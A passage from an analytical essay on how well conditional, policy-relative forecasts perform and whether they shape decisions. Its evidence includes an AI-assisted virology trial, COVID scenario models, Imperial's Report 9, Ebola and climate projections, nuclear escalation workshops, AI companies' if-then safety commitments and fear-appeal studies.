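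Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, but part of this agreement may be deference, because they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

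One aim of the project was to record in advance how forecasters would react to different results. Their median risk estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did. About 5% succeeded and the median ended at 0.2%, so if those conditional estimates came from the first survey, the panel reacted roughly as it had predicted. People may be better at predicting their reaction to a specific experiment already under way than their reaction to a milestone they think is years off.

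The panel has also made forecasts that could resolve soon. The median forecaster expects 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% if someone repeats it in 2030.

### Pandemic scenarios compared with the pandemic

The most thorough test of conditional forecasts for policy comes from epidemiology. From February 2021 to November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Each round normally had four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about one uncertain factor with two about another. For example, a round might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less contagious variant. Four to nine teams of modellers projected each scenario 12 to 52 weeks ahead, and the hub combined their results.

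*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) separates two ways a scenario projection can fail. The scenario may not happen, or it may happen and the projection may still be wrong.

In 14 of the 19 pairs of assumptions that could be checked against data, the real value lay between the high and the low assumption for most of the period. But variants that nobody had included in the scenarios made seven of the 14 rounds out of date, after 22 weeks on average. The hub cancelled another round before publication because Omicron had already made it obsolete. Across all scenarios, only 31% of the projected weeks had assumptions close enough to reality to test the models fairly. That share could never have been near 100%, because the scenarios in a round were alternatives.

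When a scenario matched events, the combined projections were useful but overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the real number 95% of the time contained it about 79% of the time. Individual models were much worse, at around 40%. On a score that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges, the Howerton evaluation found that the combined projections had 39% to 58% less error than assuming the numbers would not change. They had 41% to 104% more error than ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, which usually had newer data.

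If the models had represented the pandemic correctly, the scenarios closest to reality should have produced the best projections. This happened in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the rest, a scenario further from the truth did better, or the projection improved when the evaluators included the weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over. Some projections were therefore accurate even though their assumptions were wrong. The models also predicted only 24% of the periods when numbers rose, which is when a health department most needs a warning.

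Projections were sometimes wrong even when their main assumption was right. Two rounds in 2021 used roughly the right range for how contagious the Delta variant was, but missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. Vaccine protection had faded faster than the modellers had assumed, and people had changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. For the first Omicron wave, early data from South Africa helped the teams choose good assumptions, and the projections were among the best the hub made.

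A health department deciding whether to vaccinate children would want to know if the hub was right about the difference between the scenarios with and without vaccination. Howerton and colleagues say that this contrast is what matters for such a decision, and that they did not test it. The contrast was not tested even in a field with weekly data and established models.

### Are AI forecasters any better?

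AIRO's conditional forecasts of catastrophe come from language models, so their accuracy depends on how well these models handle conditional questions. Based on conversations with FRI staff in 2026, Astral Codex Ten reports that FRI had tested this about a year earlier and found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models did not seem to fully understand conditional questions. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters, but would not guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person.

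They also described how a model told to assume very fast AI progress raises its estimates for every question related to AI, without working out what fast progress would imply for each one. Such a model could report a higher risk under every policy without evaluating the policies.

FRI's finding that AI has reached parity with superforecasters on ordinary questions is also disputed. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that FRI's test, ForecastBench, gives forecasters the market price on questions taken from prediction markets. By August, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given, and none, including the superforecasters, had convincingly beaten it. A high score on those questions may mostly come from staying close to the price, which a model can't do when forecasting the risk of catastrophe under a treaty, because there is no reliable market price for that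 risk.

#### Testing both branches in a simulated world

ForecastBench-Sim avoids the problem of the untaken branch by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The researchers stop a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report on it. The forecaster answers questions about the next 30 to 210 turns, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. To test a causal forecast, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy run. They can then score one set of forecasts against the original game and another against the altered copy.

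Lee and colleagues tested two changes to a game, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They checked whether a model's original forecast or the one it made when given information about the change was closer to the outcome in the altered game. On average, the information improved the forecasts of all nine models, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

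The models could have made those gains while greatly underestimating the effects, because moving a forecast even a short way in the right direction improves it. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 on questions with a condition that changed nothing, so the conditional wording itself did not reduce accuracy. When the condition was the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question.

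The models also struggled with distant events in unaltered games. Their average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Freeciv has fixed rules and simple opponents, and Lee and colleagues describe their causal tests as demonstrations. A forecaster who did well on these tests might not do well with real governments, but the models' poor results in a simple game are a reason for caution about forecasts of more complicated situations.

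#### When more capable models do worse

FRI researchers found one kind of forecast that gets worse as models improve. For *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The models saw only the growth and had to give a range of forecasts for later infections. More capable models tended to be less accurate (rank correlation −0.62), but they tended to be more accurate when infections grew linearly before the fall (+0.61).

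The errors came mainly from the top of the range. Stronger models detected the exponential growth and raised the value they gave a 10% chance of being exceeded, while the bottom of their range hardly moved. When growth stopped, the top of the range was far too high. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation, but not in data on influenza, which grows less explosively.

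Identifying the data for the models removed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. In one Brazilian case, Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its forecasts still followed the trend. The middle forecast was about seven million times too high.

The pattern disappeared when the researchers scored the same forecasts as yes-or-no questions about a single threshold. AIRO's estimates of whether a catastrophe will happen are yes-or-no forecasts, so the finding does not directly count against them. But AIRO's faster-progress condition uses a point near the top of each model's own range for AI capability. If a stronger model sets that point too high, its conditional forecast describes a more extreme future than the label suggests. This risk is probably small at AIRO's six-month horizon, because stronger models did better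 over short periods, but it would be greater for a forecast of AI capability in 2040.

### How errors build up along a chain

Many forecasts of catastrophe multiply several conditional probabilities. Suppose a disaster requires four steps, and each has a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The true risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A forecaster who estimates 60% for each step gets 13%, and one who estimates 70% gets 24%.

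The total error depends on whether the separate errors are in the same direction. If each of four estimates is too high by a factor of 1.5, their product is too high by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about five. If the errors are independent and typically of that size, some cancel, and the typical error in the product is a factor of 1.5 to the power √4, or 2.25. Errors in AI forecasts probably do not cancel well. Astral Codex Ten notes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, and someone who makes that mistake at one step is likely to make it at the next.

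*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a chain of estimates to inform policy. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if a study of operational risk also had significant results. It equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. If both the added probability and the death toll were three times too high, the expected deaths would be nine times too high. Reviewers gave similar median ranges, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

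An error about one route to a disaster has less effect on the overall forecast when there are several other routes. In the wet-lab study, the median forecast for novices with AI was about five times the actual result, but correcting it lowered the median estimate of outbreak risk by only a third. The outbreak question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people, which don't depend on what AI can teach a beginner.

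Breaking a question into conditional steps can also make a forecast worse. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many forecasting prompts for language models. One prompt, written by a superforecaster, took the model through a series of conditional odds ratios and made its forecasts significantly less accurate.

### Are relative risks more reliable than levels?

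People who distrust a forecaster's estimate of the risk may still trust her view that a policy would halve it. If she overstates the risk threefold both with and without the policy, dividing one estimate by the other cancels the error. But if she makes different mistakes in the two estimates, both affect the ratio.

We can say when the ratio should be more reliable. Let the errors in the logarithms of the two risks have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in the logarithm of the ratio is then

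2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is smaller than σ² only if ρ is greater than one half. If the errors are uncorrelated, the ratio is less reliable than either of the two risks used to calculate it.

The wet-lab trial gives mixed evidence. The virologists' forecasts were 4.5 times too high for the internet group and nearly eight times too high for the AI group, but the ratio of their AI forecast to their internet forecast was only about 1.7 times too high. They had overrated beginners in general, and most of that error cancelled in the ratio. The superforecasters were almost right about the internet group, so they had little shared error to cancel, and their ratio was about 2.5 times too high. Every forecast ratio in the table was above 1 because the forecasters expected AI to help, but the actual ratio was below 1 because slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

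Even this trial could not measure the true ratio well. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, and a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have doubled the novices' chances. The trial was a much better test of the predicted success rates, and it showed that 30% and 40% were much too high.

In the virology case, estimates of the level of risk were more stable than estimates of the relative change in risk. Both panels put the outbreak risk at 0.3%, but the later panel's estimates did not show the fivefold increase that the original experts had forecast. In the nuclear study, by contrast, experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the level of risk than about the effect of the full set of policies. Their closer agreement about the effect does not show that they were right, since both groups could be wrong.

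The claim is most plausible when a policy changes only one part of a situation. A forecaster who misjudges how often nuclear crises occur will make the same mistake with and without a new crisis line, so ρ should be high. The claim is least plausible when the condition describes a very different world, such as one where AI has surpassed people at every task, because knowledge of the present world is then a poor guide to that branch but not to the other. Simulated worlds could test this. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying each starting position many times with different random events to approximate the true probability. Doing this for both the original and the altered games would let researchers compare a forecaster's error in the ratio with her error in each level.

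## Have conditional forecasts changed decisions?

A forecast changed a decision only if the decision-makers saw it in time and would otherwise have acted differently. The second condition is hard to establish because the emergency that prompts researchers to publish a forecast also gives governments other reasons to act. Pandemics provide some of the best evidence because officials have later had to explain under questioning what persuaded them.

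### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), usually called Report 9. It compared what would happen in Britain and the United States if governments did nothing, slowed the epidemic (mitigation) or made it shrink (suppression). Its model simulated individuals who met at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. The main results assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

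| Policy | Deaths, Great Britain | Deaths, United States | Peak demand for intensive care, Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 2.2 million | Over 30 times capacity |
| Best mitigation package | About 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression, over two years | 8,700–98,000 | – | About 0.2 to 2 times capacity |

In the best mitigation package, sick people and their households stayed at home and people over 70 avoided contact with others for four months. Deaths under suppression depended on which measures the government used and how early it started them.

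Ferguson and colleagues thought the first case unlikely, because people would avoid one another even without orders. The important comparison was between mitigation and suppression. According to openDemocracy, Graham Medley, who co-chaired the government's committee of modellers, told the official inquiry that Britain's strategy before the pandemic was to have an epidemic "in one wave". Report 9 concluded that even the best form of mitigation would overwhelm the hospitals. The team had reached this view only in the previous few days, after evidence from Italy and Britain showed that demand for intensive care would be about twice what planners had assumed.

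The ranking of the policies was more certain than the projected death tolls. When the team varied the number of people each case initially infected from 2.0 to 2.6, deaths in Britain ranged from 410,000 to 550,000 without action, and from 5,600 to 12,000 under the strictest form of suppression, started early. Ministers could see which policy would save the most lives without knowing the exact number, but they also had to weigh the policies' economic and social harm, which the report left out.

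A World Economic Forum article (2020), published before the end of the month, credited the report's charts with changing policy in both countries. The timing in Britain is consistent with this, as the government advised people to avoid contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Downing Street had also received an earlier version of the analysis. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), its lead counsel said that Neil Ferguson had emailed a paper to Ben Warner, a Downing Street adviser, on 10 March and was extremely keen for the prime minister to see it. That paper, published in the Inquiry's evidence as *Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2025), is dated 6 March.

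The government had the forecast in time, but witnesses disputed the popular account of the forecast's effect. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, told the Inquiry that models had not played a big part in moving the government towards lockdown. Warner's written evidence partly supported him, according to Simmons's Spectator opinion article, *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown’s dodgy models*. Ministers could also see hospitals failing in Italy. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the Inquiry's report on political decisions, explains that most scientific advice reached ministers through SAGE, a committee that gave them a consensus view. It's therefore hard to separate the effect of one team's model from that of everything else SAGE considered. Report 9 probably hastened a change of policy that had several causes.

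The American evidence is similar. The White House issued its first national guidelines on social distancing on the day Imperial published, and Ferguson told the New York Times that his team had sent an early copy the weekend before. President Trump cited the figure of 2.2 million deaths when he extended the guidelines on 29 March. Two days later, his advisers presented a forecast of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths with the guidelines in force. This shows that officials publicly justified the policy by comparing forecasts with and without it, but it is weaker evidence that the comparison was their reason for adopting the policy.

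#### The cost of acting late

The Inquiry's main criticism was that Britain's governments did "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). The Inquiry also found that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

That number is a forecast for a policy the government didn't follow, and it came from Ferguson's own team. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports a complaint by Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. An UnHerd article (2025) calls the implied 48% reduction in deaths "simply not credible". But a reduction of that size is quite possible if infections were doubling every five days, because a week's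 delay would then multiply them by about 2.6. It would be too large if people had already cut their contacts enough after the advice of 16 March. No one can observe what an earlier lockdown would have done, so the Inquiry had to judge the harm from ignoring modellers partly by using a model.

Another obstacle, according to Medley, was that ministers didn't always say which policies they were considering. Every forecast has to assume something about policy, so his committee had to guess. A forecast for a policy that no minister is considering is unlikely to affect the decision, however accurate it is. The process seems to have improved as ministers learned to ask better questions. According to *Chapter 5* of an independent report on the pandemic (2023), modelling influenced the timetable for leaving lockdown in spring 2021, when the government could give modellers specific options to compare.

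### The Ebola projection of 2014

In September 2014, Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published two forecasts for the Ebola epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone. If nothing changed, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. If 70% of patients were in treatment units or similarly safe settings by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by then. Each 30-day delay in reaching the 70% target would roughly triple the peak number of new cases a day.

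The two countries had reported about 19,000 cases by the January date. Multiplying by the CDC's correction factor of 2.5 would raise the total to about 47,000, still a thirtieth of the headline figure. Critics said the projection assumed people would keep behaving as they had in August, although communities were already changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. Defenders replied that the headline figure was for a future without further action, and that governments had acted.

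The low number of cases doesn't refute the high branch, because that branch was never a forecast of what would happen. It doesn't confirm the branch either, because cases might have fallen without most of the foreign help.

The projection's influence is also uncertain. On 16 September, a week before the CDC published it, President Obama announced that he would send up to 3,000 troops and build treatment units in Liberia. Officials could have seen the estimates before publication, and in a 2016 review of their own work, the CDC's modellers wrote that officials had used such projections in key decisions about strategy and resources. The modellers were in a position to know this, but they also had an interest in showing that their work was useful.

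Even if the projection did lead governments to send more help, some of it arrived too late to be useful. The New York Times reported in April 2015 that nine of the 11 treatment units built by the American military had never received an Ebola patient. A government knows what to do with a conditional forecast that the epidemic will end if more beds are built. But that forecast is less helpful if changes in burial practices would have ended the epidemic sooner, because the model did not include those changes as a separate option.

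### Should climate scenarios have probabilities?

Climate scientists have given governments conditional forecasts for decades. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave best estimates of warming by the end of the century for five emissions scenarios. The estimates ranged from 1.4°C above late 19th-century temperatures with very low emissions to 4.4°C with very high ones, with 2.7°C in the middle scenario. The panel did not say how likely each scenario was.

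That omission goes back to an argument in 2000 and 2001. Nebojsa Nakicenovic led an IPCC report that set out 40 emissions scenarios without giving them probabilities, and the panel used them to project warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in the journal Nature that policymakers can't manage a risk without knowing how likely it is. If the experts didn't supply probabilities, he argued, readers would make up their own. For instance, a reader could treat every temperature in the range as equally likely, which the scenarios don't support, and put the chance of more than 3.5°C at 52%.

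Arnulf Grübler and Nakicenovic replied that future emissions, unlike an uncertain physical quantity, depend on choices people haven't made yet, and that no series of past cases shows how often a society takes one path or another. They argued that any probabilities would be subjective, and that governments might dismiss a dangerous scenario because an expert had called it unlikely.

Schneider's worry was justified in at least one respect. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in Nature that many studies had presented the highest-emission scenario as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly implausible. The scenario came without a probability, and researchers and journalists had in effect given it one that was too high.

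But Grübler and Nakicenovic's view suits a government that controls the condition. A parliament choosing between emissions targets needs to know the warming under each one, but it does not need a probability for its own vote. A port authority deciding how high to build a sea wall has no control over global emissions, so it needs to know both the warming in each scenario and how likely each scenario is. Similarly, the American and Chinese governments can compare the risk from AI with and without a treaty between them, while a small country planning its emergency services also needs to know how likely they are to sign one.

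Climate scenarios also provide one of the clearest examples of a conditional forecast leading to a law. In 2018, the IPCC reported that in scenarios that kept warming to about 1.5°C, global carbon dioxide emissions fell to net zero around 2050. British ministers then asked their statutory advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, to review the national target in light of that report. The committee recommended net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and Parliament made this target law in June 2019. Protests and party politics may also have helped, but the ministers' written request is stronger evidence that the forecast influenced the decision than the timing alone.

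### Forecasts of nuclear escalation

A conditional forecast may have affected American policy on the war in Ukraine. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Carnegie Endowment study *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) says this fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later acknowledged that concern about nuclear use was also one reason America was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

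The sequence suggests that the forecast influenced the warnings, but Putin had also made public threats that autumn, which might have prompted the same warnings. Nobody can check the 50% estimate, because Russian troops withdrew from Kherson in November and the condition was never met.

Kwong and colleagues ran a pilot study to test whether better forecasts of this kind were possible. At three workshops in 2024, 36 nuclear specialists, country experts, skilled forecasters and others considered hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began in 2029 with 25 deaths. It could then cross five more thresholds: 100 more deaths, an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American use of a nuclear weapon, and a nuclear attack on an American state. Participants estimated the chance of moving from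 each threshold to the next, and could add routes that skipped some thresholds.

For one crisis with China, estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on an American state spanned 20 orders of magnitude. This is partly because differences compound when the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied. Five steps at 10% each give a chance of one in 100,000, while five at 1% each give one in ten billion.

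Kwong and colleagues hoped that people who disagreed about the total risk might still agree on where to intervene. They calculated how much the chance of an attack on an American state would fall if a given step became 1% less likely. The fall is proportional to the share of the total risk that runs through that step. If 80% of a forecaster's risk passes through American nuclear use, making that step 1% less likely cuts the total by 0.8%. The rankings were fairly consistent across the workshops. The last steps ranked highest, partly because everyone had to estimate the step-by-step route but the shortcuts were optional.

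The exercise had little effect on the participants' advice. At the second and third workshops, the organisers told each participant which step mattered most according to that person's estimates, and asked for a practical way to make it less likely. People often struggled to think of one, especially for the later steps, and they mostly recommended what they would have recommended before the exercise. The measure shows where a reduction would be most valuable, but not whether anyone knows how to achieve one or what it would cost.

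A more practical result was that the participants' estimates implied a 40% to 45% chance that, if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, it would do so before the further 100 deaths. Governments have experience of such alerts, so Kwong and colleagues suggest paying more attention to preventing early ones. They don't think forecasting can yet reliably estimate how different courses of action would change the risk, which is what a policy-relative forecast is meant to do. They advise leaders to ask for the range of individual estimates and for the route to disaster that each adviser has in mind.

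### Bringing AI forecasts to governments

In February 2026, the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting launched a competition to turn forecasts into advice that decision-makers could use. It published forecasts for five AI scenarios, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and the effect of AI on jobs. Entrants then wrote advice for a named political leader on a four-page template modelled on official briefings, with options and a recommendation. The organiser reasoned that a long review of technical risks is of little use to an official who may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

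The competition received 29 entries, including advice on British policy for autonomous weapons and on India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips. Judges with government and policy experience graded the entries, and the organiser planned to take the best to decision-makers. When he announced the results, he did not report any government adopting a recommendation. The competition shows that people can turn forecasts into usable briefs. But every brief also depends on a forecast of how much the recommended policy would change the outcome, and entrants mostly had to make that forecast themselves.

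FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, made larger claims when defending the organisation in an online debate about whether forecasting deserves its donor funding. He said that FRI's research had informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities, and that FRI had advised senior American national security officials. He also said most of the details were confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the forecasts changed a decision or merely supported one.

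Rosenberg could speak most openly about a more modest example. Forecasts from FRI's 2022 tournament suggested that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and that progress on those tests would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. He said this partly inspired a large foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, to offer grants for better tests, and the foundation's public announcement cites the tournament. These forecasts had a traceable effect on a funding decision, but they did not compare policies.

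Rosenberg thinks conditional policy forecasts, such as estimates of how much different safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers. He also says that fitting them to decision-makers' actual needs is one of the field's big challenges, and admits that forecasting has had far less impact than he had hoped. He expects AI to help, partly because officials want forecasts that draw on confidential documents, which they could give to a language model but not to a public forecasting site. He was addressing potential donors and had good reason to emphasise successes, so his admissions of shortcomings are probably more reliable than his favourable claims.

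### Promises to act when a condition is met

An if-then commitment fixes in advance what an organisation will do if a stated condition comes true. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the version AI companies have adopted, in which crossing a threshold for a dangerous ability triggers specific safety measures. Unlike a plan for a particular year, such a commitment doesn't require a forecast of when the ability will arrive. For example, a rule tied to the virology test would have taken effect as soon as o3 matched the experts, years before most forecasters expected that to happen.

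The commitment still relies on a conditional forecast. An organisation has a reason to promise action A under condition C only if it thinks P(U|C) is worryingly high and P(U|C and A) is substantially lower.

In Report 9, Ferguson and colleagues proposed and simulated a rule of this kind, under which social distancing and school closures would begin whenever weekly intensive-care cases passed a threshold and stop when cases fell to a quarter of that threshold. With all four measures in use, the simulation projected 8,700 deaths over two years for a threshold of 60 cases and 39,000 for a threshold of 400. The lower threshold kept restrictions in force only slightly longer, 78% of the time instead of 71%. Calculations like these let a government see how many more people could die if it responds slowly, before it is in an emergency and tempted to delay.

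For AI, the thresholds are harder to observe. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies have set substantially different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed them. They also warn that, without verification and enforcement, companies competing commercially tend to abandon voluntary restraint.

Anthropic's record supports that warning, with some qualification. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. The policy did lead the company to act in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with dangerous weapons.

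Anthropic weakened its promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause therefore depended on Anthropic's rivals as well as on the danger of its own models. One reason for the change is that a developer that stops alone may hardly change the chance that somebody builds superintelligence. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the original promise, and a pledge to pause was always most likely to matter in a close race.

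The company kept the less demanding commitment but not the more demanding one. One case can't establish a general rule, but it does show how little a promise binds an organisation that can rewrite it. Publishing the promise still had some value, because outsiders could see what had changed. A law or contract would have made the change harder, if someone had the power to inspect the company and enforce the rule.

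Mengesha and colleagues want governments to be able to do this, and to prepare for dangers before anyone agrees on their probability. They point out that Britain's risk register put pandemic influenza at the top from 2008 to 2020, yet Britain had not planned for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. They propose testing what a government can do across a wide range of AI emergencies and building the abilities that would help in most of them. In a small pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried.

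Mengesha and colleagues avoid probabilities by counting how many scenarios each ability would help with. This gives every scenario the same weight, so Schneider's objection applies here too. A government that adds more cyberattack scenarios to the list will find that it needs more defences against cyberattacks. They try to limit this bias by choosing scenarios systematically, and they treat the ranking as provisional. They rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice.

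## Do conditional forecasts produce more caution than a single number?

A forecast can change a government's decision without making the government more cautious. Caution here means giving up money, time or economic growth to lower a risk, for example by paying inspectors or delaying a product. A cautious decision can still be a bad one, as when a legislature passes an expensive AI law that turns out to be useless.

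In principle, either format could produce more caution. Suppose a minister knows only that Ruth and Omar, the forecasters from the first example, both put the risk of catastrophe at 7.6% and the policy's chance of passing at 30%. She guesses that the policy would halve the risk. That implies a risk of about 8.9% without it, so she expects it to remove about 4.5 percentage points. If she then sees Ruth's branches of 10% and 2%, she should be willing to spend more on the policy, because Ruth expects it to remove eight points. If she sees Omar's branches instead, she should not spend anything on it.

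Policy-relative estimates make a reader more cautious if they show that a policy reduces risk by more than she expected, and less cautious if they show a smaller reduction. They would produce more caution on average only if people tend to underestimate what policies achieve, or if seeing the risk under each policy motivates people apart from the information it gives them.

A brief search found no experiment that randomly assigned people or officials to see either a single probability or policy-relative estimates, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from research on frightening messages about health, COVID-19 and climate change, and from recent studies of messages about AI.

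### Fear with and without a remedy

*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises a model that the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 to explain why some people act on a warning and others don't. In this model, people who see a serious threat try to control the danger, for example by getting a vaccine, if they also see a response they trust. Otherwise they try to control their fear, by avoiding the message, playing it down or rejecting it. To trust a response, they must believe both that it works (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

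Readers learn only about the threat from a headline probability. A policy-relative forecast adds an estimate of how well a response would work (response efficacy), but it does little to make readers feel able to carry out that response (self-efficacy). A citizen who reads that a treaty would halve the risk, for example, has no power to adopt one.

The largest review of this research supports the idea that frightening messages work better when they offer a remedy. In 2015 the psychologist Dolores Albarracín and her colleagues combined 248 samples from 127 articles, covering more than 27,000 people (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015). On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was roughly 0.4 if the message told people they could avoid the danger, and roughly 0.2 if it did not. With an effect of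 0.2, about 58% of the people who saw the message would score above the average for those who didn't. The team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

This evidence suggests that a headline number should produce some caution by itself, and that adding an effective policy might produce more. But the larger effect comes from comparing different experiments, which also varied in other ways. Albarracín also cautioned that the studies compared more frightening with less frightening content, and not necessarily frightened people with calm ones (Medical Xpress, *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all*, 2015). A health message can also recommend something that works well and that the reader can do alone, whereas the best of the six nuclear policies in FRI's study would require every nuclear-armed state to take part and, according to the median expert,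 would remove only a quarter of the risk.

Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old debate in which opponents argue that such messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, a flipchart with frightening content made people no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than one without it. A small change in a minister's attitude is similarly weak evidence that she would vote for a costly law.

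### When people think nothing will work

Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, came closer to comparing the two formats. On 27 March 2020, they randomly assigned Americans to read a hopeful article, a fatalistic article or nothing, and analysed the answers of 851 people. Both articles began with the same paragraph about how deadly the virus was. The hopeful one then argued that social distancing worked, citing China and South Korea. The fatalistic one argued that the virus was unstoppable and should run its course.

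People who read the hopeful article intended to do more to support distancing and similar measures than those who read nothing. The difference was 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. The fatalistic article made people more fatalistic but did not change their support for the measures.

Both articles described the same threat, so the different results must come from the text that followed. The hopeful article's appeal to togetherness and its author's promise to do his part may have contributed, as well as its claim that distancing worked. The fatalistic article is also a poor substitute for a headline probability, since "10%" does not imply that nothing can be done. A better comparison would have included a fourth group that read only the paragraph about the threat.

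A large number alone can sometimes create fatalism. In *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022) studied 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, showing some a high expert estimate of how infectious the virus was and others a low one. They found that people who believed the virus was more infectious were less willing to take precautions.

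Fatalism about a high risk can be reasonable. Suppose someone expects to meet ten infectious people and could cut that to five. If each meeting carries a 5% chance of infection, the precaution lowers her total risk from 40% to 23%. If each carries a 50% chance, it lowers her risk only from 99.9% to 97%. A reader who sees a 95% probability of doom might similarly conclude that no policy could make much difference, though she would have much less reason to think so if the probability were 10%. Separate estimates for each policy would correct her conclusion if it was wrong.

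Evidence from climate research is mixed. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, studied 521 British adults. Without training in spotting manipulation, participants rated climate doom headlines 4.4 out of 7 for manipulativeness on average, compared with 3.3 for ordinary climate headlines. Each extra point was associated with a score 0.13 lower on a five-point scale of intentions to reduce their own emissions. However, every participant saw the doom headlines, so the study can't show that the headlines weakened anyone's intentions. People who already distrusted climate news may have both found the headlines manipulative and planned to do less.

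*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased people's willingness to share information about climate change the most. Support for climate policy rose most when people wrote a letter for a child to read in the future, describing what they were doing now about climate change. None of the interventions increased the number of trees that participants earned by doing a tedious task, and about half reduced it. A message that attracts attention may therefore do little for policy support, and greater support may not lead people to make an effort themselves.

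### Experiments with messages about AI

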